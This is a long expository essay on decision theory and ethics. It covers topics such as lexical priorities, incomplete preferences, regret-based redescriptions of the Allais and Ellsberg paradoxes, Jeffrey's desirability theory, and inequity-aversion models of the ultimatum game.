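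Defenders reply that a reason can come from the victim even if it depends on a preference. The sixth person is owed respect, so you ought to prefer an outcome in which you don't use them as a mere means, and that is why killing them is wrong. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that a combination of Kantian ideas and agent-relative consequentialism explains such rules better than the standard view, on which they limit how we may pursue good results. The reply answers the charge of self-absorption, but it doesn't show that we need the preference as an intermediate step, since the respect owed to the victim already seems to explain why killing them is wrong.

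Muñoz argues that the consequentializer also undermines the reason for wanting an outcome-based theory. If acting is nothing more than making things happen, it seems that only outcomes could make an act right or wrong. But someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, even when the killing leaves fewer people dead, apparently thinks an act is more than what it makes happen. Then it is no longer obvious why the best outcome should always be permissible.

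Some people treat the existence of a ranking as an argument for consequentialism. The online post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* draws on Peterson's work to argue that consequentialists can account for rights and duties, while theories based on rights and duties can't account for the importance of consequences. But the same method also works in reverse. A Kantian could say that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises happiness, and would then agree with the utilitarian about every act. Showing that each theory can be made to give the other's verdicts therefore doesn't settle which one is right.

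A single ranking also loses information. Andrew Schroeder mentions a lawyer who tricks a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause. Many people would say the lawyer acted wrongly but the result was good. A ranking that matches their verdict must put this outcome below every permissible one, perhaps next to the outcome of giving slightly too little to charity. From the ranking alone, we can't tell which acts rank low because they broke a rule and which because they did too little good.

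### Strict priorities

Dreier's recipe treats absolute rules specially. If a theory forbids breaking promises whatever the benefits, the badness of a broken promise has to be "lexically prior" to everything else. The term comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its position only among words with the same first letter. Suppose an agent gives safety this kind of priority over money, and both can vary continuously. We can write each outcome as a pair of real numbers (*x*, *y*), where *x* measures safety and *y* measures money. One pair is better than another if its *x* is higher, or if their *x* values are equal and its *y* is higher.

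This ordering is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu made the example well known in 1954. Suppose a function *u* gave every pair a real number, with better pairs getting higher numbers.

1. For every real number *x*, the pair (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0), so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0).
2. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. For each *x*, pick a rational between *u*(*x*, 0) and *u*(*x*, 1), and call it *q*(*x*).
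3. If *z* is greater than *x*, then (*z*, 0) is better than (*x*, 1). So *q*(*z*) > *u*(*z*, 0) > *u*(*x*, 1) > *q*(*x*).
4. Every real number has therefore received a different rational. But the rationals are countable, which means that we can arrange them in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers. So *u* can't exist.

Each level of safety needs its own stretch of the number line, and there is room for only countably many stretches that don't overlap.

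A complete and transitive ordering has a real-valued utility function if and only if it meets Debreu's condition. The condition requires a countable set *D* of options such that, whenever *a* is preferred to *b*, some member of *D* is at least as good as *b* and no better than *a*. The ordering of the pairs fails this condition because any pair between (*x*, 0) and (*x*, 1) also has *x* as its first number, so *D* would need a separate member for every real number.

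If the options are countable, they can all go into *D*, so a utility function always exists. We can construct one by listing the options as *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, and giving each option the sum of 1/2ⁿ for every *aₙ* that is worse than it. If *x* is better than *y*, the sum for *x* includes every term in the sum for *y*, plus the term for *y* itself, so *x* gets a higher number.

Strict priority on its own therefore does not rule out an ordinal utility function. Suppose you would never tell an extra lie for any amount of money. If *n* is the number of lies you tell and *m* is the amount of money you end up with (zero or more), the function −*n* + *m*/(*m* + 1) represents your preferences. Lies come in whole numbers and the money term is always less than 1, so no amount of money can make up for an extra lie.

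Risk is a bigger problem, as an example with three outcomes shows. In A, nobody dies and you gain a pound. In B, nobody dies and you gain nothing. In C, somebody dies. You prefer A to B and B to C. If preventing death has strict priority for you under risk too, you wouldn't accept any chance of a death, however small, for the sake of a pound. Every lottery between A and C with some chance of C is then worse than B, but the continuity axiom requires at least one of them to be better than B.

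We can't fix this by giving death a very low utility. If A has a utility of 1, B of 0 and C of −1,000,000, a gamble that gives C with probability *p* and A otherwise has an expected utility of (1 − *p*) − 1,000,000*p*. This is higher than B's utility whenever *p* is less than 1 in 1,000,001. A lower number for C makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero. The three numbers are still an ordinal utility function, but the expected utilities calculated from them don't match your preferences among gambles.

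A defender of continuity can doubt that anyone has preferences that violate it. People drive to a cheaper shop to save a pound, although driving carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian. Someone who accepts an absolute rule against killing may mean only that we must never kill deliberately, which is compatible with driving. But that person still has to explain how likely a death must be before an act counts as a killing, and verdicts about cases without risk don't settle that.

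One suggestion for making the priority hold under risk is to give a violation infinite negative value. Andrew Schroeder and *Going Algorithmic* both say a consequentializer would have to do this for an absolute ban. But if we use ordinary minus infinity, a 1 percent chance of a death and a 99 percent chance both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the safer act.

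Peterson uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large numbers that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If a death has utility −*H*, with *H* infinite, then a 1 percent chance of death contributes −0.01*H* and a 99 percent chance contributes −0.99*H*, so the safer act correctly ranks higher. This isn't a utility function if we insist on real numbers, but I think it deserves the name because it still gives each outcome one number and ranks acts by their averages.

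We could also give each outcome a list of numbers and compare the lists in order of priority. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences among lotteries can be represented this way if they satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms except continuity. This representation consists of several utility functions and a rule for using them, rather than a single utility function. The second number matters only when the first numbers are exactly equal. If avoiding deaths comes first, the agent would almost never act on any other preference, because almost any two actions differ slightly in the chance that somebody dies.

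### Goods that resist ranking

An agent with strict priorities can at least rank any two outcomes. Suppose instead that you have been offered jobs as a teacher and as a ship's engineer. You have thought about both, and neither seems better to you. The small-improvement argument, which Thornley's egg and wedding album illustrated, suggests that they aren't equally good either, because an extra £100 a year would make the teaching job better than it was, but you still wouldn't prefer it to the engineering job. So your preferences are incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

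One reply is that you don't know which job you would like more. That would also explain why £100 doesn't settle the choice, since a small bonus doesn't help someone who is unsure about a large difference. Broome has defended another reply, that it is vague which job is better, just as it can be vague whether someone is bald. The argument shows that you don't treat the jobs as equal, but it doesn't establish which of these explanations is right.

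In 1997, Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative if you haven't ranked two options yet but might do so with more thought or information. It is assertive if your considered view is that they can't be ranked. A value you never noticed is a further case. A defender who says "we could simply include it" may be right about a tentative gap, because you may eventually form a preference to include. If the gap is assertive, anyone who gives the two jobs numbers attributes to you a judgment you have considered and rejected.

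You can still choose sensibly. Brown distinguishes an option that is at least as good as every alternative from one that no alternative beats. With a complete ranking, these are the same. Neither of the two jobs is at least as good as the other, but nothing beats either of them, so you may take either. Brown thinks an option that nothing beats is one of the best, and Sen likewise held that choosing such an option is enough for maximising. But your choices may then break Dominance. If you can choose engineering, teaching, or teaching with an extra £100, engineering is acceptable and teaching without the £100 is not. Without the £100 option, plain teaching becomes acceptable, although engineering is still available.

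The usual way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions. According to *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible, which means that we could fill in the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other requirement. Each way of filling them in gives a utility function, and you prefer one option to another if every function in the set ranks it higher. Here is a simple set, with an office job added:

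| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 10 | 5 |
| Teaching with an extra £100 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Engineering | 8 | 9 |
| Office job | 8.5 | 6 |

Both functions rank teaching with the extra £100 above teaching without it. They rank teaching and engineering in opposite orders, with or without the £100, so you have no preference between the two jobs. A large enough raise would put teaching above engineering in both columns. The same approach works for risky options. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if preferences among lotteries satisfy independence, transitivity and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

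A set of utility functions is not itself a utility function, so we need a further rule to choose with it. Suppose the options are plain teaching, engineering and the office job. No single alternative beats the office job on both functions, so a rule that permits any unbeaten option would permit it. The philosopher Isaac Levi required an option to be best on at least one function, which would rule out the office job. There is some support for Levi's rule here, since tossing a coin between teaching and engineering has expected utilities of 9 and 7, which beat the office job on both functions.

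We could keep a single function if we required less of it. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly mild conditions, someone with incomplete preferences among lotteries still has a function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries they prefer. The first column of the table is such a function for the jobs, but we can't recover your preferences from it, because it also ranks teaching above engineering, which you don't. Keeping the whole set of functions avoids adding preferences you don't have. But the set is the same whether your gap is tentative or assertive, so you can't use it to decide whether to keep thinking about the two jobs or just pick one.

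## How finely outcomes may be described

Someone who can rank any two sums of money may still choose between gambles in a way that no utility function over money fits. The best-known example comes from Maurice Allais, a French economist who published it in 1953. He imagined a person making two choices, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option | Safe 1: 100 for certain | Safe 2: 100 with probability 0.11, otherwise 0 |
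| Riskier option | Risky 1: 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, 0 with probability 0.01 | Risky 2: 500 with probability 0.10, otherwise 0 |

The second choice is the first with an 0.89 chance of 100 replaced by an 0.89 chance of nothing in both options. Allais thought it reasonable to take Safe 1 and then Risky 2, and many people choose this way between similar lotteries. A hundred million is a fortune, so you might not want to accept even a 1 percent chance of leaving with nothing. In the second choice you will probably leave with nothing anyway, so you may as well try for the larger prize. When Allais put two such choices to Savage, Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. Savage later decided that such preferences were a mistake.

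The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of winning nothing at 0. Preferring Safe 1 to Risky 1 then means that *u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100). Subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides leaves 0.11*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500). But preferring Risky 2 to Safe 2 means that 0.10*u*(500) > 0.11*u*(100). No function satisfies both inequalities, however cautious the person is about money.

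We can also picture the lotteries as a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of the Independence axiom, requires us to ignore states in which both options have the same outcome. If we cover the last column, the two choices look identical, so under the principle we must answer both the same way.

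A defender of the principle can reply that the two zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes. If you draw ball 11 after choosing Risky 1, you have given up a certain fortune, so we should describe the outcome as "0 with regret" rather than just "0", as it is after Risky 2. A utility function can then fit the preferences for Safe 1 and Risky 2. Suppose 0 is worth 0, 100 is worth 10, 500 is worth 12 and "0 with regret" is worth −20. Safe 1 then scores 10 and Risky 1 scores 9.9, while Safe 2 scores 1.1 and Risky 2 scores 1.2. With these values for the money, regret has to lower utility by more than 10, which is the difference between winning 100 million and winning nothing. If 500 were worth only 11.1, a reduction of just over 1 would be enough.

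The decision analyst Howard Raiffa considered this reply in 1968 and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky was also criticizing this reply when he warned about emptiness. Once the zeros differ, the sure-thing principle would permit any combination of answers to the two choices.

### Three proposed limits

Philosophers have tried to specify when we may split one outcome into two. Broome's proposal grew out of cases in which splitting outcomes protects transitivity, a use that Filipović criticises in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Broome's character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if offered only home or the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences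 are circular unless staying at home after refusing Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing the mountains. Broome would let us separate two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is irrational for Maurice to care which trip he refused, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences violate transitivity.

This depends on what "rational" means. As Baccelli and Mongin observe, if it means only that a person's preferences are consistent, we can attribute to the person whatever preference would make the choices consistent, and the limit excludes very little. If it means that a preference is justified, we have to decide whether Maurice's idea of cowardice is a good one before we can tell whether his preferences are transitive. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*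 (2017) argues that standard decision theory can't settle this, because it assumes that the description of a problem already includes what is relevant to the agent.

Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Broome's rule misdescribes people with irrational desires. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he imagines someone who prefers *x* to *y* although rationality requires indifference, and who would pay to get *x*. Under Broome's rule, *x* and *y* have to count as one outcome, so she violates expected utility theory when she pays. But she is doing what she should given what she wants, and any fault is in her desire. This seems a good reason to separate the question of whether her desires are rational from the question of whether she acts rationally given those desires.

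Dreier raised a different problem in *Rational preference* (1996). Even if we can think of a sensible preference that would excuse someone's choices, the person may not have it. A guest who took the middle slice of cake through carelessness, for example, was not being polite. Dreier suggests that we treat two outcomes as different only when the agent prefers one to the other, and that we find out by asking.

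Asking people works well enough in the cake example, but it is less clear what to ask someone who has just made Allais's choices. They may agree that losing with Risky 1 would have been painful, but this doesn't show that they think of the zeros on ball 11 as separate outcomes, or that the pain explains both choices. The agent has to notice the distinction as well as care about it. If we instead infer the preference from the Allais choices, we are again fitting utilities to choices after the fact.

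Philip Pettit's rule separates outcomes when they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much to Dreier's rule, since the properties someone desires are the reasons for their preferences. The two rules can give different results if the properties balance out. A window seat with little legroom might be exactly as good to you as an aisle seat with more, so Pettit would separate the seats and Dreier would not. But outcomes with the same utility contribute the same amount to an average whether or not we separate them. Of the three rules, Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's, and would use Broome's as a stopgap in easy cases where nobody can ask the agent.

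### Working the feelings out in full

Baccelli and Mongin mainly object that all three limits accept the redescription as it stands. The table with one "0 with regret" is incomplete, because someone prone to regret would also be annoyed to draw ball 5 after choosing Safe 1 and miss the 500 million. The redescription also rescues the sure-thing principle only vacuously, by making it irrelevant. They argue that a real explanation would show that the principle and the first preference together require the second preference. And the table makes no use of the theories of regret and disappointment that economists have already worked out. Their 2021 test applies those theories to see what happens to the principle and to Allais's choices.

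They begin with a simple theory of regret. For each ball, an option's regret is the difference between the utility of what it pays and the utility of the best prize on offer for that ball. The minimax-regret rule says to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the utilities used above, the regrets are:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
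| Risky 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The regrets are the same in both choices, so the rule favours the safe option each time. This satisfies the sure-thing principle but does not produce the Allais pattern. More elaborate rules that compare options ball by ball have the same result. If you draw ball 11 after choosing Risky 2, Safe 2 would have paid you 100 million, just as Safe 1 would have in the first choice, so on this account getting 0 on ball 11 involves regret in both choices.

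This depends on both options using the same ball. If each lottery has its own draw, regret can produce Allais-like choices, as Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They use a related pair of choices from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Koch and colleagues give each outcome a value that depends on what you got and what the other option would have paid. The formula, from the economist David Bell, is

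money received + 1 − e^(−λ*r*),

where *r* is the amount you received minus the amount you would have received from the other option, and λ sets the strength of the feeling.

With λ at 0.003, the certain $3,000 scores about 2,985 and the 80 percent gamble about 1,580. In the second choice, the $4,000 gamble scores about −820 and the $3,000 gamble about −23,700. So the formula matches what most people choose, but not for the reason behind "0 with regret", which assumed that the second choice involves hardly any regret. In the formula, the $3,000 gamble scores so low because there is a 15 percent chance that it pays nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4,000.

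Koch and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, provided that the outcomes include what the other option would have paid. The independence axiom then no longer connects the two choices. This fully answers the charge of ignoring existing theory. But the axiom only permits this pattern of choices, and the prediction comes from Bell's formula.

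Disappointment is a comparison with what the same option might have paid. Baccelli and Mongin use another rule of Bell's, which deducts a penalty when a prize falls short of the option's average winnings. The averages are 100 for Safe 1, 139 for Risky 1, 11 for Safe 2 and 50 for Risky 2. Suppose that small shortfalls barely matter and large ones hurt, so that the penalties for falling short by 11, 39, 50 and 139 are 0.01, 0.04, 0.06 and 20. The values are then:

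| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky 1 | 12 | −20 | 9.96 | 9.86 |
| Safe 2 | 10 | 10 | −0.01 | 1.09 |
| Risky 2 | 12 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 1.15 |

This person chooses Safe 1 and Risky 2, as Allais did. Baccelli and Mongin say that comparing each option's worst value, instead of its average, gives the same result, but this seems to be a slip. The worst value is −0.01 for Safe 2 and −0.06 for Risky 2, so their rule would favour Safe 2, as it would whenever larger shortfalls carry larger penalties.

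Including these feelings in the outcomes means giving up the sure-thing principle. When the prize on balls 12–100 falls from 100 to 0, the value of getting nothing on ball 11 rises from −20 to −0.06, so we can't ignore balls 12–100 even though both options pay the same on them. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that nobody can use these feelings to keep both the principle and the Allais pattern.

This conclusion holds if the principle applies to sums of money. If "0 after expecting 139" counts as a separate outcome, the table above is an ordinary table of utilities, its last column lists expected utilities, and the person does not violate the principle. The remaining complaint is that the principle then explains nothing. That is fair, but it may be too much to expect a consistency condition to explain why people mind disappointment.

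*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, an earlier paper by the same pair (Mongin and Baccelli 2020), argues that it is more natural to leave the outcome as 0 and put the feeling into how we evaluate it. The paper also uses the Reduction axiom against describing the outcome as "0 with regret". We can stage Risky 1 as an 89 percent chance of 100 million and an 11 percent chance of entering a further lottery, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Risky 2 is the same except that the 89 percent chance is of nothing. Suppose you enter the further lottery and lose. In either case the earlier draw is over and you have just missed 500 million, so there seems to be no reason to feel regret in one case and not the other. But you could answer that in the first case you remember turning down a certain 100 million, so the argument is not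 decisive against someone who regrets giving up certainty.

Baccelli and Mongin think redescription does much better with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow, but the mix is unknown. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn to one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, but prefer a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay $100 on yellow.

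Here it helps to split the states instead of the outcomes, and to ask both how many balls are black and which ball comes out. Suppose that zero, one and two black balls are equally likely, and that the person takes the square root of the chance of winning in each case before averaging:

| Bet | No black balls | One black | Two black | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
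| Black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.46 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

The square root lowers the value of a bet whose chances vary, so the person prefers the bets with known odds. This rule implies Ellsberg's choices, as Baccelli and Mongin wanted, rather than merely being consistent with them. But the calculation as a whole no longer maximises expected utility, so the defender has revised the theory to save part of it.

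### Outcomes in the wrong states

Rich outcomes also cause a technical problem for Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from bets. If you would rather win a good prize if it rains than if it snows, you must think rain is more likely. To make such comparisons, the theorem requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, which Broome calls the Rectangular Field Assumption. These assignments include constant acts, such as the miserable wet stroll, which have the same outcome in every state, even those without rain.

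A constant act is easy to imagine when the outcomes are plain sums of money, and Safe 1 is an example. But if "0 with regret" is an outcome, there must be an act that leads to it whichever ball comes out. The regret was meant to come from losing a gamble, and this act involves no gamble. If "100 without having taken any risk" is an outcome, there must also be an act that leads to it on ball 11 and pays nothing on every other ball, even though that act is risky. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a similar problem, because it requires lotteries that combine any outcomes in any proportions.

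Savage can't go back to coarse outcomes, because he also assumes that how good an outcome is does not depend on the state in which it occurs. *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and the theorem then requires an act that gives you lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. Adding detail to the outcomes makes the assumption more plausible, but it also increases the number of absurd acts the theorem requires. Dreier thinks it doesn't much matter if some of the acts are impossible, but the theorem is supposed to start from preferences that a rational agent has, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a preference about a contradiction.

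### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, has no such acts. It assigns values to propositions, meaning anything that can be true or false, such as "it rains on Saturday" or "I buy lemonade". We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. Its value, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, is the average value of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if it is true:

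Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) × P(*pᵢ* | *p*)

Suppose that if you buy lemonade, the weekend will be hot with probability 0.7, and that lemonade is worth 8 to you in hot weather and 2 in cold. The desirability of buying it is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. Suppose also that if the weekend is hot, a friend will join you with probability 0.5, and that lemonade in hot weather is worth 10 with the friend and 6 without. The sum becomes 0.35 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, which is still 6.2. Describing the possibilities more finely doesn't change the result as long as the values of the parts, weighted by probability, average to the value of the whole. The agent also doesn't have to rank "lemonade in hot weather, when it is cold", because the theory leaves out propositions that the agent considers impossible.

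The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem. Under its main axiom, Averaging, if *p* and *q* can't both be true, then "*p* or *q*" is no better than the better of them and no worse than the worse. Averaging is much weaker than the sure-thing principle. A further axiom, Impartiality, is harder to justify, and Jeffrey admitted that he included it because the proof depends on it.

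Unlike in Savage's theory, the same preferences may fit two different probability functions, which can even disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from preferences dislike this. The philosopher James Joyce replies that we should not expect preferences alone to reveal so much, and that we can add axioms about belief directly. Mongin and Baccelli also object that the theorem needs an infinitely divisible set of propositions, though they grant that Savage's needs infinitely many states. They further object that leaving out everything with zero probability is awkward in game theory.

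### What could have happened

Jeffrey's theory allows for "0 with regret" but doesn't explain what it is. If we assume that winning nothing is equally desirable however it comes about, the theory as usually applied also conflicts with Allais's choices. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson point this out in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), where they also discuss an example from the economist Peter Diamond. Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney. Many people think tossing a coin is better than simply giving the kidney to either of them. But if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the value of the toss is an average of the two, so it can't be higher than both.

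Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory to counterfactual propositions, which are about what would have happened if things had gone differently. In the simplest version, each possibility is a pair of worlds, one for what is actually true and one for what would have been true under some supposition. The agent assigns a probability and a utility to each pair, and Jeffrey's formula still applies.

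Diamond's preference is then for "the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails" over "the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, and he would have got it on tails too". Allais's preference is that winning nothing after taking a risk is worse if the other option would have guaranteed a prize. This restores the contrast that disappeared in the regret table, because on ball 11 Safe 2 would have paid just as much as Safe 1, but only Safe 1 was guaranteed to pay.

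Bradley and Stefánsson argue that their approach is less ad hoc than Broome's, which adds regret to one example and fairness to the other. Whether the other option guaranteed a prize is a fact about the lotteries on offer, so a theorist can't attach it to an outcome at will. This improves on an unexplained label, although the agent may still care about such facts to any degree or not at all. They say their explanation is partial, because it doesn't account for why people care about what might have been.

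Their framework also distinguishes two easily confused ideas. Ethical actualism is the view that only what actually happens matters. Separability, the idea behind the sure-thing principle, is the view that what would happen in one state contributes to an act's value independently of what would happen in another. You could reject ethical actualism and keep separability, for example by putting a fixed value on the fact that Ann would have got the kidney on tails. They show that expected utility theory in their sense requires both, and conclude that rationality doesn't require us to maximise expected utility.

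A defender of rich outcomes can accept nearly all of this and still call the result expected utility theory. If an outcome includes what would have happened otherwise, an agent who follows Bradley and Stefánsson's version of Jeffrey's formula averages the utilities of outcomes.

### Schwarz's case for rich outcomes

Schwarz would put no substantial limit on what an outcome may include. He thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy and derive the laws of supply and demand, so they assume that people attach utilities to material goods. Schwarz reads utility broadly because philosophers mostly want a general account of how someone should act given their goals and information.

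So there is nothing suspicious about having "0 with regret" in the table. Schwarz denies that sums of money are privileged descriptions of outcomes, whereas calling "0 with regret" a redescription suggests that "0" was the correct description and has been tampered with. His alternative is also not improvised for each new puzzle, because he can let outcomes be complete possible worlds, as in Brown's model, or use Jeffrey's theory and describe outcomes just finely enough to settle everything that matters to the agent.

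Schwarz accepts that the theory then predicts no behaviour by itself. *Decision Theory* describes a similar response to the charge of emptiness, which treats expected utility theory as a way of organising what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires, rather than a standard the agent could fail. In Schwarz's version, an agent can still fail. Allais's choices are a mistake for someone who cares only about money, although we can't tell from the choices alone that the person has made a mistake.

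Someone who wants predictions has to add assumptions, which can go in the rule for combining outcomes or in the utility function. Lara Buchak keeps the outcome as plain 0 and changes the rule, adding a function that represents how willing a person is to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad. Schwarz would rather keep the rule and restrict the utility function, and he notes that Richard Pettigrew has shown how to restate Buchak's theory in this form. Mongin and Baccelli think that developing theories of regret this way would be hopelessly impractical, and Schwarz allows that they may be right.

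## Fairness in games whose payoffs are meant to include everything

A game is a situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists usually adopt the convention that the payoffs, the numbers in a game's table, are utilities in the broad sense. They are supposed to already take account of everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other players.

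If a game's payoffs already include everything a player cares about, it is odd for the player to ask whether to be fair. Suppose the payoff table gives you 5 for keeping a cake and 4 for sharing it. If you share it because that is fairer, you are counting fairness twice, since the 4 already includes it. If fairness really would lead you to share, one of the numbers is wrong, and the table describes a different game from the one you are playing.

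The LessWrong post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* asks whether a "true" Ultimatum Game could exist. If the payoffs are money, the payoff table leaves out the players' sense of fairness. If they are utilities, the table is supposed to include all the players' values already, yet we still ask people to use their own values to resolve the dilemma. A commenter replied that some people really are selfish enough for such a game to exist, and that we should bring in our own values only where the game's description doesn't specify any.

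Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, use terms that avoid the puzzle. They call the rules and the material results, typically sums of money, a game form, and they add the players' utilities separately. We can sensibly ask whether to be fair in a game form, because it leaves out how much fairness matters to the players. They also reserve the word "payoffs" for the money, so "money" and "utilities" are safer terms.

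### The ultimatum game in the laboratory

Suppose the two players in the Ultimatum Game, a proposer and a responder, have £10 to divide. If both care only about money and know this about each other, the responder will accept any positive offer, because refusing would leave them both with nothing. The proposer foresees this and will offer a penny or nothing.

These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. There are other equilibria, such as one in which the responder would refuse anything below £4 and the proposer therefore offers £4. Game theorists usually dismiss this equilibrium, because a responder who cared only about money would not carry out the threat if the proposer offered £3.

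Real players behave differently from the prediction. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), collected 875 offers from nine experiments. About 71 percent of the offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Responders often refused low offers, and were more likely to refuse the lower the offer was. Large sums made little difference. In an Indonesian experiment in which the players divided about three months' income, 57 percent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 percent.

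### Fairness as a dislike of unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain these results without giving up the assumption that players are rational, so they put fairness into the utility function. With two players, it is

*U* = own money − α × (amount by which you are behind) − β × (amount by which you are ahead).

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero. The parameter α measures envy, and β measures how much you dislike having more than the other player. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α.

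Suppose the proposer offers *s* pounds out of 10, where *s* is less than 5. The proposer keeps 10 − *s*, so accepting leaves the responder behind by 10 − 2*s*. Refusing gives both players nothing, which has a utility of 0. The responder is therefore willing to accept if

*s* − α(10 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, or equivalently *s* ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α).

If α is 1/3, the lowest acceptable share is £2. An offer of £1 would leave the responder £8 behind, with a utility of 1 − 8/3, or about −1.67, so the responder does better by refusing. If α is 0.75, the lowest acceptable share rises to £3. This share approaches £5 as α increases but never reaches it.

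A proposer with a β above 0.5 will offer half, because giving away a pound reduces the gap by two pounds. A proposer with a lower β who knows the responder's α will offer the lowest share the responder will accept. An entirely selfish proposer may therefore make a fairly generous offer to an envious responder.

This function makes real predictions. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a game in four countries in which nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their function predicts this result whatever the players' values of α and β. Since no single proposer can prevent an unequal result, each would rather outbid the others and get something than lose and still be behind. The same preferences can therefore produce roughly equal shares in one game and very unequal shares in another.

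The function can also be wrong. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* describes experiments in Papua New Guinea in which responders commonly refused offers of more than half. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, accepting £8 would have a utility of 8 − 6β, which is positive whenever β is less than 1, so the responder would accept. We could fit the refusals by allowing a β of 1.5, but Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values because people would then throw away money just to be less far ahead. CORE Econ mentions another possible motive, that a large gift creates a debt that may be hard to repay. Including this motive would require another term in the function.

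In a later survey, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, Fehr and Schmidt warn against letting utility be any function of how much money each person gets, since this yields very few testable restrictions. But even that permissive assumption clearly implies that a choice between two divisions of the money should not depend on how those divisions came about.

### The same offer with different alternatives

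Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this implication in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). Proposers could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2, or they could choose one alternative that varied from game to game. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 percent of responders refused the 8–2 offer, but only 9 percent refused it when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10.

In both games, accepting gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and refusing gives both nothing. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, accepting has a utility of 2 − 6α whatever else the proposer could have done, so each responder should treat the offer the same way in both games. Collins, in *Reciprocity*, explains the difference by what the offer suggests about the proposer, whose intentions seem bad if the alternative was to offer 5 and good if it was to offer 0.

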